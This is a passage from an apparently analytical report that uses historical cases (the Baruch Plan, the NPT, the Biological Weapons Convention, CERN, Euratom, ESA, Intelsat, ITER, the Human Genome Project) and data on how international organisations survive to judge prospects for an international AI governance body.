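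Zaidi and Dafoe call the early survey of Soviet resources a hidden American veto and list it among the changes that made the official plan more hawkish than the consultants' version. But the consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first task. A more tactful negotiator could have softened the demand for a survey but not removed it, because the Authority could not control uranium without knowing where it was. Each stage of the plan would also have changed what either side could get by leaving. Such shifts in power can break up any body whose members start from unequal positions.

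### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival proposal five days after Baruch's speech.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
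|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The Authority | The Authority, with more mining and refining left to private firms | Each country, for peaceful purposes only |
| When the American bombs go | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who responds to a violation | Other countries, alone or together | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |

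In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to suspend the veto in atomic matters because the time between a violation and a finished bomb would be too short for debate.

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by threatening war, which they could do without the Security Council's permission. Contemporary reporting in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* supports them, because the American-backed proposals recognised that a grave violation might justify self-defence. Baruch had little room to compromise because he had told the American public so often that the veto mattered.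 Negotiators for an AI body could make the same mistake by arguing for years over who votes on sanctions that nobody would impose on the United States or China.

The Soviet position on inspection changed. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its case looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Molotov's and Stalin's cables, cautions that this does not mean either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

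In December the Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, the talks reached a declared stalemate in May 1948 and were suspended in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

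### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had enough separate causes that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. Neither government met the participation condition. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry with an oxcart, and many officials in Washington expected to keep their monopoly for years. They also valued the bomb as a substitute for the large army they were sending home.

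Compliance would have been just as difficult. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have exposed Soviet military weaknesses, and the same kind of security risk has defeated many later agreements. The consultants had hoped to denature bomb material as a technical safeguard, but nobody has found a way to do it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, only very different circumstances might have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, or rough equality between the two countries in nuclear and conventional forces.

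Bertrand Goldschmidt, then scientific adviser to the French delegation, was more hopeful. He recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a further Soviet proposal in 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought such a treaty could have greatly slowed or even avoided the arms race if every country had joined. He put the world's stock of atomic bombs at about half a dozen in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948. With so few, the United States could not have hidden many from inspectors.

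This is a good argument that disarmament would have been easier to verify in 1947 than at any time since. It does not explain why Stalin would have stopped his own programme, and Gromyko's recollection suggests he would not have. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe had far less evidence from Moscow than from Washington, and a single failure cannot prove that every version of the plan was impossible. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the case to AI, suggests that targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. The history of the twenty years after the plan failed fits that view.

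In one respect, international control is more promising for AI than it was for the bomb in 1946, because the United States and China both have advanced AI industries and neither would have to open its territory to a rival with a monopoly. It is less promising in other respects. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, while many people still consider the dangers of AI speculative. Governments also controlled nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s and gave up little income by restricting it.

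### How Congress ended an alliance's research

The United States had already shared the bomb project with Britain, its closest ally, and that partnership broke down too. In 1941 British scientists were ahead, and their government responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. A year later the American programme was much larger. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Winston Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset". By the time Britain wanted to merge the two programmes, American officials had begun to restrict what they shared.

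Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange results freely, but sharing information about large plants required special arrangements. British scientists worked on the bomb itself at Los Alamos, but the Americans kept them away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

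In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt did not consult Congress about this agreement or the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and few American officials knew of either. After he died, the American government could not find its copy of the 1944 agreement.

Congress then passed the McMahon Act of August 1946, which put American atomic energy under a civilian commission and barred the government from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The United Nations was failing to agree on those safeguards. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British physicist, had hardened opinion in Washington. Senator Brien McMahon later told Churchill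 that there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Neither side had to cheat for the nuclear partnership between the United States and Britain to end. The United States already had the bomb and gained little from British research, so keeping the secret to itself seemed both safer and more popular. Britain's remaining leverage was its claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948, Britain gave up much of that uranium, and its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for information in nine limited areas.

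Britain meanwhile built its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, a few weeks after Sputnik alarmed Americans about their lead. President Eisenhower asked Congress to change the law, and an amendment in July 1958 allowed the US government to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain was the only country that qualified, and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day. In 2024 they removed its expiry date.

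Cooperation therefore returned when Britain needed it least. Britain already had a hydrogen bomb, so sharing a design with it changed the balance between the partners very little, and it now had discoveries of its own to offer the United States. This is discouraging for countries that hope to join an AI body as junior partners. They could protect themselves better than Britain did by insisting that the leading country's legislature approve the founding treaty, although a later legislature could still repeal the law approving it.

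The comparison fails mainly because AI advances faster than nuclear technology did. Britain could survive twelve years of separation because it could rebuild most of what it had lost before it fell too far behind. A country cut off from a leading AI laboratory for even two years might find its knowledge obsolete. On the other hand, it could keep its copies of a shared model, whereas British scientists could not take a reactor home. The US government could also harm an AI partnership without acting against the shared laboratory directly, by forbidding American companies to sell the partnership chips or computing time.

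### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with far less power than Baruch's Authority would have had. It owns no uranium mines and runs no power stations. Its main task is to inspect nuclear plants that countries run themselves, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had called hopeless.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required most countries to accept these inspections. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In return they could expect help with civilian nuclear power, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

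Nearly every country eventually accepted the unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Joining was easier for Japan and West Germany because the United States had promised to defend them, and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, was already inspecting West German plants. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but six decades later only nine did. The treaty was only part of the reason, since American protection and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged many countries.

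The IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a country could build a bomb. It aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one weapon, go missing. For plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, which takes longer to prepare, the goal is about three months. But inspectors originally checked mainly what governments had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a research centre that the inspectors visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which allows wider access in countries that accept it.

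North Korea's withdrawal shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. In 1992 the agency's laboratory tests contradicted what the country had declared about its plutonium, and inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave its first notice of withdrawal. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but it broke down in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew. Other governments had years of warning but did not stop the programme, because an attack could have started a war on the Korean peninsula and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

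An AI bargain modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty might let the United States and China continue frontier development while other countries accept limits in exchange for access to the results. Middle-sized countries with no frontier laboratory would lose little at first. However, the treaty's members could give up the bomb and still have nuclear electricity, whereas the most powerful AI systems may be both the most dangerous and the most profitable. It would also be hard to promise access without spreading the capability itself.

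Inspectors would also lose their best method, which is checking for missing material. An audit can reveal a plutonium theft because the stock shrinks, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips are easier to count, but a fixed limit on them would weaken as algorithms improved, while the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has not changed much since 1945. The IAEA deals with governments, whereas an AI inspectorate would spend much of its time inside companies that regard their training methods as trade secrets.

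### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a better guide to what happens when an agreement has no inspectors. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows them to keep dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where each great power has the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

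Joining was easy for the United States, since President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. He did so partly because his advisers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The Soviet Union also joined and served as one of the treaty's three official keepers, but it greatly expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time.

Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected a leak from the site but could not prove it.

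The programme's civilian side remained largely hidden until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, acknowledged the violations in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the visits broke down within a few years, and the large military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

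Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans had kept a secret programme too. Inspections might have corrected that mistake, but governments have never agreed on them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that visits would miss determined cheats while exposing its defensive research and its drug companies' secrets. The drug companies had lobbied hard to protect those secrets, and AI companies might do the same if inspectors asked to see how they train their models.

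In some ways, AI research is more like biology than nuclear weapons development. The same people and equipment can serve harmless or dangerous ends, private companies do much of the work, and a small team can sometimes repeat what a large one discovered. But training a frontier model requires thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can find more easily than a few fermenters in a vaccine factory. Negotiators would therefore have less reason to leave inspection out of an AI agreement than out of a biological weapons agreement.

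An international AI body would need to detect cheating more than the Biological Weapons Convention did. The Soviet Union broke the convention for well over a decade but gained little military advantage, so the countries that complied were not harmed. If one member of an AI body secretly developed far better systems for that long, the others might be unable to recover.

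## Joint civilian laboratories and technology ventures

States have been more successful at sharing civilian research than at sharing control of nuclear weapons. CERN has lasted over 70 years, and Intelsat, which ran a worldwide satellite network, lasted 37 years before its members privatised it. But Euratom's joint reactor research lost its members' support within about ten years, and a joint European rocket never put a satellite into orbit. These ventures differed in how much military or commercial value the work had, whether any member could afford it alone, how strictly members insisted on receiving contracts worth what they had paid in, and whether one member dominated.

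### CERN's founding bargain

In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that Western European countries pool money for scientific instruments that none could afford alone. Krige (2004) recounts in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that many Europeans expected the new laboratory to have both a particle accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Rabi insisted on leaving the reactor out. He thought each government would put its national interest and its private nuclear dealings with Washington ahead of a joint programme, because reactors meant atomic power. An accelerator could help rebuild European physics without directly strengthening any country's industry or army.

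The laboratory served American interests, although the United States never joined. Washington wanted many of its own physicists back at work on weapons, and it could read the Europeans' published research. It also wanted West German scientists inside a joint institution that did no military research.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) reflects Rabi's caution. The laboratory does no military work and must make its results available to everyone, but members may withhold information for national security reasons. Members pay in proportion to national income but have one vote each, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia.

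Some clauses address problems in the coalition models. The convention took effect only after seven states responsible for at least 75% of the budget had ratified it. A state that joins late must help pay for machines the others have already built, so it gains little by waiting. A member that gives notice of withdrawal stays in, and keeps paying, until the end of the following financial year.

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, adds two reasons for CERN's success. CERN does not guarantee its members a "fair return", meaning contracts worth as much as their contributions. Several members also closed their national physics laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN, so leaving would have meant abandoning the field or starting again.

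Spain left CERN at the end of 1968 and rejoined in 1983. Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that the Spanish government said it could not afford its share of a budget that was growing to pay for a new accelerator. While Spain was out, its physicists could still read everything CERN published, but Spain could not take an accelerator with it, and there was no race that leaving could help it win.

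### Fusion research at CERN

In 1958 the same governments considered working in the same laboratory on a more valuable subject, controlled nuclear fusion. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs the episode from archives. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were declassifying some of their fusion research, and CERN's managers wanted new work for engineers who would soon finish its main accelerator. France and Italy, which were behind in fusion, favoured a joint effort with Euratom.

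Britain was ahead, and its delegates resisted the plan. In late June they and their allies reduced it to a study group that could survey the field but not do research. One British adviser admitted privately that this could look like "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest". A week later, Britain signed its new nuclear agreement with the United States.

The study group advised against a joint laboratory in 1959. Britain built its own at Culham, near Oxford, and hired the group's chairman, John Adams, as its first director.

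Fusion power had also turned out to be much further away than physicists had hoped, and the Scandinavians feared that it would take money from particle physics, so British opposition was not the only cause. Still, this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of joint laboratories comes, because the members and the institution were the same. Cooperation failed on the subject with strategic value, largely because the leader preferred to work alone. Cooperation on fusion became easier once the next machine was too expensive for most countries. Europe's joint fusion experiment, JET, began operating at Culham in 1983.

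### The end of cooperation with Russia

Although CERN bans military work, the war in Ukraine still disrupted its cooperation with Russia. Russia was never a full member, but about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion of February 2022. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks, then decided in December 2023 not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024.

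Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of the scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. The other partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment. CERN kept a separate agreement with the international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow, though Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget. But according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), the two institutions barred each other's scientists from their scientific councils and committees and cancelled their joint conferences.

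The CERN Council ended cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, not because of anything Russian physicists had done in the laboratory. An AI body that included rivals could also lose a member over a dispute unrelated to AI. CERN coped because it had more than two years to reassign Russia's tasks and Russia did only a small part of the work. An AI body could not replace the United States or China as easily.

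### Euratom and national reactors

Euratom began in 1958 with six members. *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) contrasts CERN's dedication to pure research with Euratom's mainly economic and political aims. Euratom's founders wanted to create a European nuclear industry, the kind of work Rabi had kept out of CERN.

France had the most advanced nuclear programme of the six. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* explains that France supported Euratom partly to keep watch on West Germany and partly to get help paying for a uranium enrichment plant, but meant to run its military and energy programmes independently. It also favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium, which it had. Its partners had no weapons programmes and preferred American reactors fuelled with enriched uranium from the United States.

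Euratom's treaty neither pooled nor coordinated national research, so members duplicated one another's work. They also demanded fair return, meaning that each wanted spending at home in proportion to what it paid in. The joint research centre ended up split among four countries, and its sites received their limited funding in small instalments. *The ORGEL Project* (Leny and Orlowski, 1971), written for the European Commission, covers the ten-year history of a reactor design that Euratom did develop itself. No member built a power station of that type.

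By 1965 Euratom was in crisis, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, and it later gave up its industrial ambitions to concentrate on research such as fusion. Fears of an oil shortage had faded, which made nuclear power less urgent. Euratom still exists, so an organisation's survival can hide the failure of its original purpose. France gained less from its independence than it had hoped, because it abandoned natural-uranium reactors in 1969 as too costly.

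### A rocket in national pieces

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) had a similar weakness. In 1960 Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile and offered it to its neighbours as the first stage of a joint space rocket, Europa. France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites. Each government managed its own contractors, and ELDO's small secretariat had little authority over any of them.

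Europa flew 11 times between 1964 and 1971 and never reached orbit. The British stage usually worked, but the parts above it failed in different ways. An inquiry into the last launch blamed poor integration of the electrical systems, the sort of fault that arises when nobody is in charge of the whole rocket. The estimated cost had roughly tripled by 1966. Britain, which could buy American launches more cheaply, negotiated its share down from 39% to 27% and then stopped making new commitments. The remaining members abandoned Europa in 1973.

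ELDO's sister organisation, the European Space Research Organisation, did better. It built scientific satellites, awarded the contracts itself and relied on American rockets for launches. Seven of its satellites reached orbit between 1968 and 1972. In 1973 the governments agreed to merge the two organisations into the European Space Agency (ESA), and they signed its convention in 1975.

The merger was possible because each large member could lead the project it cared about most. France took charge of a new rocket, Ariane, and paid over 60% of its cost. West Germany led the development of a laboratory for the American space shuttle, and Britain led that of a maritime communications satellite. All members pay for ESA's science in proportion to national income, but they choose which of the other programmes to join. Ariane first flew in 1979 and became a commercial success.

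ESA also follows fair return, giving members contracts roughly in proportion to their contributions, so the rule does not by itself ruin a joint venture. It did the most harm in ELDO, where each country controlled a separate part of one rocket. On Ariane, the French space agency managed the whole design and other countries' firms supplied parts. The other members had to let France lead, which is much easier to accept with a rocket than with an AI system that might determine which countries dominate others.

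### Intelsat and its American majority

Communications satellites had obvious commercial and strategic value, and the United States could have built a worldwide network by itself. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it wanted partners. In 1961 the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a shared network that reached poor countries would win it influence there, while the telephone company AT&T was planning a network mainly for rich countries. The United States also needed foreign governments to permit ground stations on their territory. The Europeans considered building a rival system but lacked the technology.

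The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project. Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical information. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions required another 12.5 percentage points from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, enough to pass such a decision with the United States, so the Europeans alone could delay it but not block it.

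Contracts went to members in proportion to their investment only if their firms matched competitors on price and quality. This avoided the scattering of money that had weakened Euratom, although American firms won most of the early work.

Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted poor terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, ended the American company COMSAT's role as manager, and made regional networks easier to create. In Powell's bargaining model, a leader that foresees such a decline may break up the partnership. The United States accepted the decline because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

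American dominance also encouraged competitors. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the French case for Ariane, a European rocket. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the United States had less reason to support it after the Cold War. The members privatised it in 2001.

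#### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure for a project that would be the sole developer of AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build its models. Non-member countries that stopped their own frontier training could use the models cheaply, while those that continued would lose access to AI-related trade.

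The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would hold only 15% between them, so the United States would need nearly all of their votes or some from later members. The plan also lets companies buy nonvoting shares. If they bought all 23% on offer and only voting shares counted, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself and would need other founders only to meet the six-founder rule.

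Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut any of them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encryption needed to use the models. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project's AI, but they would not stop it from starting again with its own chips and domestic researchers.

Forethought presents the design as unfinished and its conclusions as tentative. It also acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in important ways. AI has greater military value, private companies own most of the chips, and the United States depends more on allies than it did for satellites, especially to make chips. That dependence gives the allies bargaining power that Europe lacked in 1964, but it could also lead them to hold out longer for better terms.

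The timing of the renegotiation is a harder problem. Under the draft treaty, members would agree permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States' allies in Intelsat were gaining strength when they renegotiated. After AGI, the United States might be so far ahead that it no longer needed its partners, and the promise to renegotiate would then be worth very little to them.

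Intelsat was also not a partnership between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a much smaller network of its own in 1971. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept a permanent American majority. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting foreigners buy shares in AI companies instead, which it argues is more practical and fits existing incentives better. Shareholders would receive some of the profits, but in a crisis they would still depend on the company's home government.

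### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has kept rivals together for longer. It grew out of a proposal Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan in 1985. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction cost, and the other members, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India, cover about 9% each. Members mostly contribute parts that their own industries make, because each wants to learn how to build a fusion reactor.

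This leads to odd arrangements. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. South Korea and Europe divided the nine sections of the reactor vessel between them, and the edges of the first sections did not match the design closely enough to be welded as planned. In 2006 the members expected to build the machine for about 5 billion euros and start it in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and full fusion operation in 2039. The cost has passed 20 billion euros.

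The United States left ITER in 1999 after Congress cut its funding. The other members redesigned the reactor at about half the cost, and the United States returned in 2003. In 2008, Congress again cut funding, providing almost nothing for a year. Russia has remained a member and continued to deliver parts since it invaded Ukraine. Contributions in kind make ITER slow, but they also make it hard to break up, because every member holds something the others need and keeps the skills it acquires.

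Private companies now hope to overtake ITER. By mid-2025 investors had put nearly 10 billion dollars into fusion companies. One of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, was building a much smaller reactor with stronger magnets and planned to start it in 2027. No member has left ITER in response, perhaps because nobody expects the first working reactor to give its owner power over everyone else. An 18-year delay like ITER's would leave an AI laboratory with nothing worth sharing. However, members could contribute computing time more easily than reactor parts, because a data centre in one country doesn't have to fit precisely into a machine in another to be useful.

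### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project was a public effort to read all the DNA in a typical set of human chromosomes. It began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a target date of 2005. The United States and Britain did most of the work, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and later China did the rest. Each country funded its own laboratories, and the consortium divided the genome among them.

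At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to publish new stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours. Germany's programme had planned to give companies three months' early access. The American and British leaders made rapid release a condition of taking part, and the Germans gave way. The threat of exclusion was credible because the others could have sequenced Germany's share themselves.

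In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. It planned to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its support for the main British laboratory. The public consortium moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, then brought the draft forward to spring 2000. It concentrated the work in its five largest centres, which left smaller partners with less to do.

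The Bermuda rules let Celera download the consortium's data every day and give nothing back, but each release also reduced what Celera could sell. Talks on combining the two efforts failed in early 2000, when the consortium objected that Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the merged data for up to five years. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House that June. The consortium's draft covered about 90% of the genome and had many gaps, which it filled by 2003. Celera soon turned to developing drugs.

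The consortium survived because it did not need to finish first to achieve its goal of keeping the genome public; it only had to publish early. A joint AI laboratory could not safely do the same, because publishing a dangerous model would help everyone who wanted to misuse it. The consortium also lowered its standards for a while to keep up. Gaps in a genome do little harm and are easy to fill later, but a frontier laboratory that tested its models less to keep up with a private rival would behave like the reckless teams in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model.

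### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Venture | Military or commercial value | Member best able to go alone | How members shared the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Low | None, for the largest machines | One main site, no guaranteed return | Lasting since 1954 |
| Euratom reactor research | High | France | Fair return, four sites | In crisis by 1965 |
| ELDO | High | Britain or France | One piece of the rocket each | Abandoned in 1973 |
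| ESA | Fairly high | France | Fair return, one manager per project | Lasting since 1975 |
| Intelsat | High | United States | Competitive contracts | Privatised in 2001 |
| ITER | High, but distant | Several | Parts made at home | Lasting, but very late |
| Human Genome Project | Moderate | United States | A share of the genome each | Finished in 2003 |

None of these conditions separates all the lasting ventures from the failures. Intelsat and ESA lasted even though they handled valuable technology, and the Human Genome Project lasted even though the United States could have sequenced the genome without help. The most vulnerable ventures combined valuable work with an important member that preferred its own alternative, as France did in Euratom and Britain did over fusion. Intelsat avoided this because its strongest member wanted partners for political reasons and the others had no alternative.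 These are only seven well-known cases, and hindsight makes any such pattern look neater than it was.

Frontier AI has high commercial and military value, and the United States, China and several companies can each develop it alone. In these respects it resembles Euratom's reactors more than CERN's accelerators. Frazier doubts that governments would pool their AI resources as CERN's members did in particle physics, because so many governments want national champions.

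Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and wants its project to fund runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If frontier AI became that expensive, even large countries might need partners. But Chatham House points out that AI computing is modular, so a state can start small and add chips as it can afford them. A collider, by contrast, is useless until it is finished. A member that left an AI project could also keep its copies of the models.

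Middle-sized countries more closely resemble CERN's founders, since few of them could build a frontier model alone and none is likely to win a race by leaving. Safety research also meets more of the conditions CERN had than capability research does, because researchers can publish much of it and its military value is usually lower. But companies own the systems that safety researchers most need to study, whereas CERN owned the machines its physicists needed.

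## Survival records and experiments

Political scientists have compiled records of hundreds of international organisations over two centuries to see how often such bodies fail. Hardly any of these organisations did work like frontier AI research, so the records give only a rough starting estimate of how long a shared body might last. Laboratory experiments and role-playing games can match the AI problem more closely, but their participants are students and volunteers, not governments.

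### How international organisations end

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. About half of those had lasted less than twenty years, and the average was 23 years. That average understates how long organisations last, because it leaves out the 343 that survived. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

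Organisations counted as dead in this record had often been reorganised. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 that died, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. ELDO and its more successful sister organisation both count as deaths because they merged into the European Space Agency. Members dissolved 58 organisations outright, and 48 faded away. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried on elsewhere in 21 cases.

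von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, use a stricter definition that excludes mergers and replacements. They count 136 deaths among 532 organisations. Their estimates imply that in any given year a technical or scientific organisation is about half as likely to die as an economic one, while a security organisation is about 1.75 times as likely, though the security figure is imprecise. A joint frontier laboratory would be both technical and important to its members' security, so it is hard to say which of these rates applies. A joint safety laboratory has a better claim to the lower one.

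Organisations with large and varied memberships also tend to survive longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that they can shift their activities when problems arise in one region or subject. Alternatively, they may ask less of their members, which would make their survival less impressive.

Some organisations survive while doing almost nothing. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classed about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as functioning, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past level. This method would detect an AI body that had stopped working, but it could miss a busy laboratory whose models had fallen two years behind those of private companies.

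### Staff, flexibility and war

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether charters affect which bodies last, using a random sample of 150 organisations. Only the size of the secretariat helped to predict which ones died, and those with more staff lasted longer. Flexible rules, such as escape clauses, withdrawal procedures and majority voting, made no detectable difference.

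This fits poorly with theories that recommend escape clauses and trial periods, although such clauses might still persuade states to join. The result for staff is also less useful than it looks, because governments probably give large staffs to the organisations they value most. Hiring more people would not necessarily save a body its members no longer wanted. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and claim only an association between staff size and survival.

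Researchers disagree about the effect of war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that deaths of organisations rose sharply around the two world wars, with 19% of existing organisations dying in the 1910s alone. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect on death from wars between members or from shifts in power, but their sample is smaller and they count replacement separately from death. In the 2024 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the First World War multiplied the risk of death by about nine, while the effect of the Second was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There have been too few wars on that scale to infer much from the data about how an AI body would fare in a conflict over Taiwan.

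### Which states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists 387 withdrawals by states from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The cases come mainly from news reports, which may have missed some quiet departures from obscure bodies. About 90% of threats to withdraw do not lead to withdrawal.

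A state is more likely to leave if its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members, or if it is losing power relative to them. Powell's model of a declining leader would predict the second pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain it slightly differently, arguing that a declining state threatens to leave while the threat still gives it leverage, whereas a rising state can wait for better terms. Under either explanation, an AI body should worry most about a leading member whose lead is shrinking.

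They find no consistent link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments, though other researchers have found one. They also find no evidence that states leave organisations with strong powers more often, which is reassuring for a body that needs inspectors and penalties.

One member's departure seldom leads others to leave, except when that member is a powerful state. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight other countries left within five years.

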